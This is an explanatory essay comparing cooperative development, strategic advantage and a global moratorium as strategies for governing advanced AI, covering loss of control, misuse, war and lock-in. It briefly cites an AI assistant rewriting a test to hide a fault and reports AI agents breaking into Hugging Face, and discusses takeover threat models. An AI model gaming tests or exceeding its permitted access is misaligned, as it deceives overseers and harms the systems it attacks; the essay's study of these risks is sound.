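# Cooperative development, strategic advantage and global moratorium: three strategies for governing advanced AI, and the risk of locking in bad values

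## What the three strategies are and what they try to prevent

AI governance means deciding who may build and use powerful artificial intelligence, how fast, and under what rules. Most of it deals with existing systems, but some researchers ask what overall plan governments and companies should follow before the arrival of AI that could reshape the economy and upset the balance of power between states. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) groups the proposed plans into three strategies. Under *cooperative development*, several developers advance under shared rules and use their lead over less careful rivals to build defences. Under *strategic advantage*, one state or a small alliance tries to build the technology first and keep others from catching up. Under a *global moratorium*, a binding international agreement halts development above a set threshold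 until stated conditions are met.

Which strategy looks best depends on how hard advanced AI will be to control, how soon it comes and what people could do with it.

### The terms of the debate

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to Open Philanthropy's 2016 post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One example from that year is AI that does everything human scientists do to develop a new technology, without human help. The definition is hard to pin down because it rests on effects. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, conceded that most people who meet it misunderstand it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change on that scale would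 amount to. Martin and colleagues base their own timeline estimates on something easier to recognise, AI that can fully stand in for a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work that matters. A single system would qualify if it outdid the best virologists at virology, the best generals at planning a campaign, and the best people in other professions at their work. An AI that only matched ordinary office workers would not be superintelligent, though it could well be transformative if it were cheap and millions of copies ran at once.

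*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. An AI assistant is misaligned in a small way if a programmer tells it to repair a fault and it instead rewrites the test so that the fault no longer shows. A system can be aligned even if its developers' goals are bad, as when a secret police force builds a system to track dissidents and it does exactly that. Nobody knows how hard it will be to align transformative AI, and Martin and colleagues rate the possible levels of difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, present techniques are enough, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Levels 4 to 7 need methods that are still experimental, such as probes that read a model's internal states. From level 8 up, alignment would need a fundamentally new approach, and at the top of the scale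 it is impossible.

A *timeline* is how long someone expects it to take for transformative AI to arrive. A short timeline is under 5 years, a medium one is 5 to 20 years, and a long one is over 20 years.

*Takeoff speed* is how fast AI goes from limited usefulness to automating most work or exceeding humans. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a fast case in which 10,000 copies of an AI each do first-rate AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if the overall gain were only tenfold, ten years of progress would take one year. The tenfold figure is an illustration, not a forecast.

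The *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to cause destruction with widely available AI compared with how easy it is to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology, because an engineered virus spreads while researchers are still looking for a cure. The balance in software is more mixed. A browser whose maker patches it constantly resists attacks fairly well, while the control software of a power grid may go without a patch for years.

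An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of the value humanity's future could have had. A pandemic that killed everyone would be a clear example. *Lock-in* means that a set of values, a regime or an institution has become extremely hard to change for a very long time, as when a world government uses AI surveillance to defeat every revolt. The two ideas overlap, but lock-in isn't always an existential catastrophe, because humanity could also lock in something tolerable.

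### Four dangers

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four outcomes that any strategy has to avoid: loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, on a team that wants the world to halt frontier AI development.

Loss of control means that misaligned AI takes power from humanity in pursuit of its own goals, with extinction as the likely result. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Much of their case for a halt depends on this claim, but they refer readers to earlier work instead of arguing it at length. Hendrycks and colleagues give their strongest warning about handing AI research over to AI entirely, at full speed and with the safeguards now available. They also describe how people could lose control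 more slowly, without any AI rebellion. Firms and armies that rely on AI outcompete those that hold back, each step looks sensible, and eventually people cannot switch the systems off without wrecking their own livelihoods.

One precedent for AI misuse is the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, in which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, despite its limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear what a similar group could do with an AI that explained step by step how to design and spread a pathogen. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international expert assessment, notes substantial uncertainty about how much AI adds to this danger in practice, because producing such weapons still involves practical barriers.

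Great powers could go to war over advanced AI before anyone has built it. A state may strike while it still can if it fears that a rival is close to a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder overrule all rivals. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Because fear alone could prompt an attack, the danger exists even if the advantage would never have materialised. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against advocates of a race that if superintelligence really would bring decisive military power, and states really do put survival first, then racing for it invites the conflict that the racers hope to win.

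The remaining danger is stable authoritarian rule. Even AI that worked exactly as its owners intended could run surveillance thorough enough to make a totalitarian regime impossible to overthrow.

A plan that reduces one of these dangers can easily make another worse. Restricting the technology to a few actors makes misuse by terrorists less likely, but it also puts those actors in a position to rule everyone else. Much of the disagreement over the three strategies is about which of these trade-offs to accept.

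### The division of 2024

Martin and colleagues published their analysis in December 2024. They drew the three strategies from a review of the governance literature and from conversations with experts. They wrote for people who try to influence Western governments, American states such as California, international summits and the leading AI companies, so by "strategy" they mean something for advocates to push for. Writing for this audience also gives the scheme a Western slant. Strategic advantage is a plan for the United States and its allies, and China appears mostly as a possible partner or adversary.

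Martin and colleagues name supporters of each strategy: Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the AI company Anthropic for cooperative development; the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner for strategic advantage; and MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI for a global moratorium. They consider all three feasible in principle, but expect cooperative development to be the easiest for advocates to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest.

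The strategies are compared using a ranking of outcomes, meant as a set of rules of thumb that people with quite different moral and political views could share. The top priority is to avoid both extinction and a permanent future in which suffering outweighs flourishing. The second is to avoid lock-ins that fall far short of what was possible, even if most lives in them are worth living. One example is a surveillance state with an unaccountable elite, which is secure against existential risks but severely limits what people can become. Meeting this second aim requires a world at least as good as present Western liberal democracies. The third priority is to avoid any unnecessary lock-in, even of good values, since locking in values slightly better than today's would still prevent further improvement. The last is to achieve a secure, pluralistic world in which moral and political progress continues.

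This order gives limited guidance because the later aims apply only once the world has secured the earlier ones, and no real strategy secures any of them for certain. A government that must choose between a slightly higher risk of extinction and a much higher risk of permanent tyranny can't use the order to weigh one against the other. Ranking the surveillance state second is also questionable, because if it lost most of the value the future could have had, it would itself be an existential catastrophe and belong at the top.

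Martin and colleagues distinguish strategies from *theories of victory*, a phrase from warfare that Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, had applied to AI. A theory of victory first describes an end state in which existential risk from AI is negligible and stays so, with an expected time to failure of several hundred or thousand years, and then explains how to reach it. Convergence Analysis discusses three such end states: an indefinite moratorium; an "AI leviathan", meaning a single AI system or AI-equipped agency with the power to enforce security; and a world in which defensive uses of AI permanently outpace offensive ones. It also requires that an end state leave humanity's options open, which rules out locking in even a future that is safe but mediocre.

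These end states are easy to confuse with the three strategies, but a strategy concerns what to do now and in the coming years, and the same first move can serve different ends. *A Narrow Path*, a report that Martin and colleagues cite, calls for a twenty-year moratorium followed by renewed development under better institutions, so its moratorium is a means to an end state that looks more like cooperative development. A strategy can also achieve its own aim, such as preventing a war, without bringing lasting security. Strategies and end states are not fully separate, though, because Convergence Analysis counts a plausible strategy as half of any theory of victory.

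### Two rival divisions of 2025

Within months, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had grouped the strategies differently. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They treat AI as a national security problem, and they list three existing strategies and reject them all.

The *hands-off* strategy lifts every restriction, including compulsory tests for weapons capabilities, export controls on AI chips, and limits on the open release of advanced models. Hendrycks and colleagues think it depends on the belief that AI favours defenders, which they reject. The *moratorium* strategy they describe is a voluntary halt once AI shows some hazardous capability such as hacking. They object that militaries want those capabilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the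 other of continuing in secret. The *monopoly* strategy gathers development into one project, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project, that seeks global dominance. They expect China to act against such a project long before it finished. Their own "Multipolar Strategy" combines deterrence through threats of sabotage, measures to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and investment in economic and military strength.

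Barnett and Scher, who list the 2024 analysis among the closest earlier work, describe ways events might unfold, whether or not anyone would recommend them. In the scenario they favour, states build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere, and eventually use it to impose a halt. In another, the US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. In a third, "light-touch" development, companies remain in charge with little interference, much as in 2025. In a fourth, "threat of sabotage", great powers hold back each other's AI by threatening to wreck it.

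| Martin and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | No counterpart | Light-touch, in part |
| Strategic advantage | Monopoly | US national project |
| Global moratorium | Moratorium, but voluntary | Off switch and halt |
| No counterpart | Hands-off | Light-touch, in part |
| No counterpart | Deterrence, within their own Multipolar Strategy | Threat of sabotage |

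All three papers describe a bid for dominance and a halt to development, but they do not always mean the same kind of halt. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium without verification, whereas the plan by Martin and colleagues includes binding controls and verification. The objection from Hendrycks and colleagues therefore concerns whether states could ever set up such a regime, and does not address what it would achieve if they did.

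Barnett and Scher have no separate scenario for cooperative development, but parts of it appear as possible endings of light-touch development. In one ending, developers in democratic countries build defences good enough that hostile AI no longer poses a threat. In another, the United States and China monitor each other's projects and raise capabilities slowly. Barnett and Scher doubt both, because they expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to outpace any defence, and because both endings depend on alignment being fairly easy.

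They also rate each scenario's risk on the four dangers. Light-touch development is high on loss of control and misuse, and medium on war and lock-in. The US project is high on everything except misuse. Mutual sabotage is high on war, low on misuse and medium on the other two. A halt is low on everything except lock-in, where it is medium; they concede elsewhere that someone could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends. These ratings are judgements by two authors who favour a halt. The high ratings for light-touch development also don't necessarily apply to cooperative development, whose 2024 version ranges from incentives for private firms to strict regulation and even "soft nationalisation", in which a few favoured developers work closely with a government.

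### Pace and strategy

Acceleration, the wish to build advanced AI as fast as possible, is a view about pace. A strategy also has to settle who builds the technology, who controls it, and what the leaders do with their lead. People who agree about pace can still disagree on all of these.

Buterin's *defensive acceleration* is a fast form of cooperative development that speeds up technologies that protect people and discourages those that favour attackers. Martin and colleagues are warier of speeding up AI progress as a whole, which they think cooperative developers should do only where the gain in defences outweighs the loss of time to prepare. Strategic advantage requires a state to move faster than its rivals to keep a lead, but the timing of the sprint still matters. If transformative AI is decades away, sprinting early provokes an arms race and shortens the timeline without bringing the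 advantage any sooner. Hands-off development relies most on speed, on the theory that restrictions would slow American companies and let China win.

Similarly, slow AI progress does not show which strategy is in use. A *pause* is a temporary stop by any actor, whether one company, one state or all of them. A company can pause for a month under cooperative development, and a national project with a comfortable lead can use some of that lead to pause for safety work. A global moratorium is narrower, because it binds every state and ends only on stated conditions. In Barnett and Scher's sabotage scenario, AI advances slowly even though the great powers may not have agreed on anything.

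## Cooperative development and the use of lead time for defence

Supporters of cooperative development expect dangerous AI capabilities to reach careless and hostile people eventually, whatever governments do, so much depends on how many months defenders have to prepare before then.

### From a new capability to a working defence

Suppose a developer trains an AI system that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. The developer first checks that the system is aligned, because a misaligned one might hide flaws instead of reporting them. It then gives access to the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and power grids, but not to the general public. The maintainers use the system to find flaws, write fixes and persuade users to install them. When a less careful developer later releases an equally capable system, attackers can use it too, but the maintainers will already have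 fixed most of the flaws it could have found.

Governments also benefit from this order of events. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that they focus on the few firms with the most advanced models, partly because this gives the state a "preview" of what many more people will soon be able to do.

Martin and colleagues list other uses for the lead. In biodefence, AI could help design countermeasures to new viruses. In alignment research, it could do much of the work of making the next generation of systems safe. In decision support, it could forecast a policy's effects or assess an adversary's intentions, which might stop two governments from misreading each other in a crisis. Trusted AI could also take over profitable work that misaligned systems might otherwise do, leaving those systems less money and computing power to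 gain.

Some of these systems may far exceed human ability, but Martin and colleagues want people to keep making the final decisions for as long as possible. They think this matters more here than under strategic advantage, because competition among several developers could otherwise run out of control. People may not be able to keep that role for long. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that he finds it hard to imagine people staying in control of an intelligence a thousand times greater than theirs, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Human approval isn't much of a safeguard if the official giving it can no longer judge the system's advice.

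A defence helps only once it is in place. If *b* is the time it takes to build, *d* the time it takes to install, and *g* the time between defenders first getting access to a capability and attackers getting it, then the defence arrives in time when *b* + *d* ≤ *g*. AI might shorten *b* a great deal, but it does less to shorten *d*, which depends on budgets, staff and habits.

The reasons to expect the gap to close are mostly economic. Ball estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400% a year, and the price of compute is falling too, so he expects a capability that is expensive today to cost a tenth as much within about 12 months. Open-weight models make control harder still, because anyone can download their trained parameters and remove the safeguards, often with little compute. Ball concludes that nobody should expect absolute control over all AI development and that governance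 should aim for "a modicum of order".

Developers and governments can still try to lengthen the gap between the leader and its rivals by protecting models against theft and requiring safety tests that slow careless firms more than careful ones. Going faster is less reliable. If the leader reaches a capability in March instead of June, and its rivals copy the methods and arrive in July instead of October, the gap is still four months and everyone has lost three months of preparation.

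### Shulman, Buterin and Karnofsky

Three writers have worked out versions of the strategy that differ mainly in who does the defending.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, puts most weight on governments making better decisions. In his 2024 interviews with the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he argued that trustworthy AI advisers could have improved the response to COVID-19 by telling leaders early how much harm the disease would do and which measures would work. Because politicians won't rely on an adviser that a rival may have rigged, Shulman wants different parties, including different states, to be able to check how such systems were trained. He also argues that replacing soldiers with obedient machines would remove an obstacle to coups, since soldiers may refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. He therefore wants several branches of government to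 be able to verify that military AI will not help anyone seize power.

Shulman's version offers some protection against the abuse of AI by a country's own rulers, which better security measures and vaccines cannot prevent. But governments would have to do the most when they have the least experience with the technology. A leader may also understand a forecast and still ignore it because acting on it would lose votes.

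Buterin relies much less on central government. His 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, which introduced defensive acceleration, covers both physical and digital defences. Air filters and ultraviolet light can reduce the spread of airborne disease, and cryptography can let people prove a fact about themselves without handing over their data. The essay also includes tools that help people judge disputed information, such as the notes that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. Buterin prefers defences that don't require people to trust a central authority, because an authority powerful enough to protect everyone could also oppress them.

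Many of these defences can also be put in place before the threat exists. An air filter works against a virus that nobody has identified yet, so a city can install it years before anyone has the AI to design that virus. But private markets tend to provide too few of these defences, because the owner of an office block pays for the filters while much of the benefit goes to people who never enter the building. Buterin does not think defence will always be enough. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested a temporary worldwide cut in available compute as a last resort, to give defenders more time.

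Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, gives the central role to a responsible AI developer. In *Racing through a Minefield* (2022), he compares AI developers to people racing across a minefield, where one person's mistake can kill everybody. A careful developer has to find a safe path and also stop the others from setting off a mine. Part of his answer is "defensive deployment", in which the developer holds back an AI system while it might cause a catastrophe. Once the system is safe, the developer deploys it urgently to protect the world against the systems of less careful rivals, since waiting too long is also dangerous.

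In practice, such a developer would strengthen defenders, for instance by giving a government an AI system that finds security holes, and would fill the economic niches that a dangerous system could occupy. Martin and colleagues consider a plan from Anthropic similar to this one. Under Anthropic's plan, the company verifies that its AI is aligned and then hands it to the government or another accountable body for defensive use.

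Karnofsky's version is the quickest of the three to carry out, because it needs only one capable developer and a willing customer. It also depends on that developer judging its own product correctly while rivals catch up. An outside body could check that judgement, but every month spent checking would shorten the developer's lead.

### What defenders can do in four to seven months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about 4 months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months.

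Neither figure is exactly the gap *g*. Developers often have a model for some time before they release it, and defenders who get access then gain extra weeks. Theft would shorten the gap, and so would users tricking a closed model into helping with an attack. An open-weight model might also match a closed one on a test but do worse on a real network. Still, the estimates give a reasonable idea of the gap's scale, and they suggest it is short.

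The cost of compute gives defenders a little more time. If prices fall steadily at Ball's rate of a factor of ten a year, an attack that needs $100,000 of compute on the first day would need about $46,000 after four months and $26,000 after seven. The expense keeps out some amateurs for a while, but not a criminal group with a decent budget.

How much defenders achieve during the lead time depends mostly on how quickly people install patches. If a new AI system revealed a serious software flaw and the maintainers wrote a patch at once, owners in a well-run sector might patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months, while those in a badly run sector might take a year to patch half.

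| Time since the repair became available | Still vulnerable, well-run sector | Still vulnerable, badly run sector |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 79% |
| 7 months | 9% | 67% |
| 12 months | 2% | 50% |

The rates are invented, but browsers that update themselves do get patched much faster than the control software of a power grid. With these rates, three extra months of lead remove most of the remaining danger in the well-run sector but very little in the other. For hospitals and utilities, governments would do better to pay for maintenance staff and spare equipment now than to hope for a slightly longer lead.

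Biodefence is slower. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, despite an enormous effort. Manufacturing and vaccinating took much longer. AI might cut the design work to days, but people would still have to run trials, build production lines and deliver doses. Four to seven months is probably enough for the firms that make DNA to improve their screening for dangerous orders, if they cooperate. Refitting a country's buildings with better ventilation would take longer, so that work has to start before the dangerous capability exists.

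Decision support has the opposite problem. A ministry can gain access to a forecasting system in an afternoon, but no one should trust the system in a crisis until it has a record of correct forecasts, which takes time to build. The leaders can apply the results of alignment research to their own models immediately, but those results protect the world from a careless developer's model only if that developer uses them too.

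So the present gap suits cyberdefence in well-maintained systems. Elsewhere cooperative development depends on preparations that don't need the newest AI at all.

### Where the strategy can fail

Lead time is hardest to use for defence in a fast takeoff. In an example by Hendrycks and colleagues, automated research makes progress ten times as fast, so a rival four months behind would trail by what used to be 40 months of progress. Defenders would still have four months to prepare, but attackers' capabilities would grow far more in that time, and the people needed to put defences in place, such as electricians and hospital managers, would not work ten times as fast.

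If AI improves much faster than it spreads, a lead of a few months may also give its holder a strong strategic advantage, and rivals who foresee this have a reason to race. Supporters of cooperative development want a lead long enough to build defences but too small to let the leader dominate everyone else, and during a fast takeoff there may be no such lead. Martin and colleagues reply that AI decision support could help governments through such a period, and that binding international agreements would matter more. They admit that the strategy becomes more dangerous. Their reply also requires governments to have working decision support and the agreements in place beforehand, because a few weeks is too short to negotiate a treaty.

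The strategy is also less likely to work if attack remains much easier than defence. A lead of several years would not help against a weapon with no practical counter. Defenders also have to succeed nearly every time, and a failure could cause a pandemic, which is far less tolerable than a stolen database. Cooperative developers can answer that they have some choice over the order of inventions, so they can work on detection and protection first and withhold the few capabilities that mainly help attackers. Buterin's physical defences help because they work against whole classes of disease. This is a good answer only while no one else can build the withheld capabilities. Once open-weight developers can build them too, safety depends on the defences.

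The strategy could also fail in a more ordinary way, through weak regulation. Critics expect rules that burden law-abiding firms, leave reckless ones alone and give the public a false sense of security. They add that regulators may end up checking paperwork because they cannot yet measure alignment well. Large firms may also capture the regulator and have it write rules that suit them. Martin and colleagues point to aviation safety and nuclear non-proliferation as successes. Aviation is an encouraging example, but it became safer because people investigated many crashes, and the first AI disaster might be too large to learn from.

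Ball objects more specifically to the fixed thresholds that several laws have used to define the most advanced models. Today's frontier models soon become ordinary, so the rules come to cover small firms that cannot cope with them. Many thresholds also failed to cover "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to training after the main training run. Ball would instead regulate the leading firms as a whole, including the models they use only internally.

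He also doubts that a single central regulator could keep up. Under his proposal, the government authorises several private bodies to inspect AI developers. A developer that joins voluntarily and meets a body's standards is protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing its AI. The bodies compete with one another, and safeguards are meant to keep them from attracting developers with lenient standards. Such a body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they exchanged it directly.

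This could make careful American firms more careful, and it is easier to set up than a large agency. It does less to slow the firms that most need to slow down for cooperative development to work. A reckless developer can decline to join, and protection from American lawsuits gives little incentive to a foreign company that gives its models away and has no assets in the United States.

It is also unclear how careful the leading developers are. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that responsibility lay with OpenAI's management, "not a group of agents", and that the laboratories were free to slow down at any time, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. The incident complicates the argument for lead time, which treats the leader's system as the defender's tool and a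 later copy as the threat. Here the leader's own agents were the attackers, and the outside world had no time to prepare. Supporters reply that the strategy does not depend on trusting the laboratories, because public pressure, market incentives and regulators can make them behave responsibly. After the July incident, that reply holds only if regulators can see what a company does with a model before the company releases it.

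Finally, cooperation within one country can turn into a national lead. If all the leading firms are American and share their best systems only with the American government, foreign governments will see this as very like the pursuit of strategic advantage. Martin and colleagues expect this to happen if national efforts lack international coordination, and think government control of the technology makes it more likely. Fast diffusion reduces the danger, since rivals who can always catch up have less reason to panic, but it also leaves less time to prepare defences. A better remedy is to share the defences without sharing the model. For example, an American company can send Chinese hospitals fixes for software flaws without sharing the AI that found them, though this would not reassure Chinese military leaders who worry about what else the AI can do.

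### What governments and companies have agreed

The cooperation that existed by late November 2026 was thin, and most of it concerned communication.

On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, including systems well below the level that researchers call superintelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. External auditors could still help cooperative development, because they might notice a dangerous system before its release. But the accord does not apply to foreign developers or those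 who refuse to sign, so it does little to lengthen the lead time for defence.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their existing trade talks, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to disclose. Bessent had earlier said he hoped to agree on risks including runaway agents and non-state actors. These are sensible subjects for rivals to start with, because neither government gains if a terrorist group acquires a dangerous model.

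Washington also set a limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Bessent described the purpose more fully on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between them. Of the topics under discussion, shared testing practice comes closest to cooperative development, because it could help both countries recognise a dangerous system before it spreads.

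Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said the next day they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option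 to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

A shared norm on military decisions could make an accidental war less likely, if both armies follow it. It would not change the pace of AI development or improve cyberdefence or biodefence. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's remote use of advanced chips. Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was arguing for lead time on behalf of one country, which shows how easily the reasoning behind cooperative development can be used to support strategic advantage.

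The Chinese and US governments confirmed another round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網.

The G20 summit follows in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). AI and advanced manufacturing form one of the three main themes of the American programme, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. The summit is unlikely to produce new international rules. A White House official said in September that the United States would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). Without such a body, governments could still fund defences and exchange warnings, but nobody would apply common safety tests to the developers who are catching up.

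## Strategic advantage and what a lead in AI could secure

Supporters of strategic advantage doubt that a few months of preparation can protect the world once dangerous AI has spread. They want one state or alliance to get far enough ahead to stop the spread.

### Five steps and their assumptions

Under this plan, a government first brings together the best researchers, much of the available compute and the security of a military laboratory in one project, or in a few companies it supervises closely. This only helps if the combined effort moves faster and leaks less than several competing companies would. The companies have made their progress so far by competing, and merging them would delay the work.

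The government also tries to slow its rivals, mainly by denying them chips. Chips suit export controls because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a licensing scheme in which a seller names the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors visit data centres to check that the chips are still there. A chip can also work out roughly which country it is in by timing signals from several known landmarks, and its built-in software can shut it down if it has crossed a border without permission.

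Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect such features to be perfectly secure and want them mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. China is harder to hold back because it has its own chip factories. This step assumes that compute remains the bottleneck and that a rival can't make, smuggle or rent enough of it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests. That is good evidence that compute matters, but it doesn't show how far behind a rival with a third as many chips would be.

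The project must then reach aligned transformative AI before anyone else. Its lead has to be long enough to solve alignment, including any extra months a careful developer spends on safety while a reckless one carries on.

After that, the leader turns its technical lead into a decisive strategic advantage. A powerful new weapon may not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves a rival's nuclear deterrent intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overcomes it. A cyberweapon that could black out a whole country would give its owner subnuclear dominance, but the victim could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. To overrule every rival, the leader would need AI that could defeat nuclear deterrence, and would have to build the necessary equipment before the others caught up.

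Finally, the leader uses its position to stop dangerous projects elsewhere, by offering rewards or using force. It has to be able to find those projects, and its citizens and allies have to trust that it won't keep the power for itself.

If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones had worked, the whole plan would have about a 33% chance of success. The 80% figure is invented. Partial success could still be worth having, since a state that never came to dominate might gain some time for safety work, but it might also start an arms race and gain nothing.

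### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this strategy in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compares a lead in superintelligence to the American lead over Iraq in military technology during the 1991 Gulf War. He estimates that the American lead was 20 to 30 years. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in troops or tanks, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

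Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a two-year lead would be worth at least 20 years of progress at the old pace, about the same as the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. He thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the side behind, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable missile launchers, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Nobody has built any of this, and his argument depends on much of it working.

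He also wants the lead for safety reasons. Suppose the project finds a worrying sign in its newest system and needs six months to investigate. With a two-year lead it would still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would fall four months behind, so its leaders would probably continue without investigating.

Aschenbrenner has little hope for an AI treaty. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a state could gain that lead by secretly breaking a treaty.

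He does not assume that the United States will stay ahead. As of 2024 he thought Chinese AI chips offered a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's for the same money. But chip manufacturing is a small part of the cost of a data centre, and China builds power stations much faster than the United States does. Above all, he thought Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms or the trained models.

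His answer, in *IV. The Project*, is a government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive work, and then superintelligence. He predicted it would be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He argues that private companies can't withstand a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He describes the programme mainly as a prediction, although he also thinks it is the only sane option.

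Allied democracies would join the programme. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer its rivals a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules. The weak point is the timing, because rivals would have to trust a promise that they could no longer punish the United States for breaking. That gives them a strong reason to act earlier. Aschenbrenner himself expects great temptation to strike first in this period.

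### Hammond and the case against diffusion

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, worries less about who wins the AI race than about what happens when everybody has AI. In his 2023 essays *AI and Leviathan*, he asks readers to imagine that anyone could buy glasses that see through walls. People would change their habits, owners would shield their buildings, and governments would restrict the glasses. He expects AI to require adjustments like these from many institutions at once, and thinks governments that adjust too slowly will lose ground to private actors. Martin and colleagues count him as a supporter of strategic advantage, though he mostly forecasts centralisation and sees destructive misuse of AI as the alternative.

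One argument for state control of advanced AI doesn't depend on American values being the best. Suppose one person in a million would try to release an engineered plague if AI made it easy. If ten million people had such an AI, about ten would try. If only the 500 members of a state project had it, the expected number would be 0.0005. On this view, control by any reasonably accountable state, even one that is far from ideal, is better than wide diffusion of a technology that favours attackers.

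The argument is sound but omits misuse by the state itself, which could do more harm than any terrorist. It also depends on the state remaining accountable, and a government that can overrule every rival abroad may also be able to ignore its own courts and voters. A global moratorium would keep the technology from terrorists too, so supporters of strategic advantage also have to show that other states would refuse a moratorium or break it.

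### How large the lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept for much of their argument that advanced AI could let one state dominate the rest, but they doubt that getting there first would be enough to secure dominance. If AI passes through a series of capability levels, a state at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A race usually produces the smaller gap.

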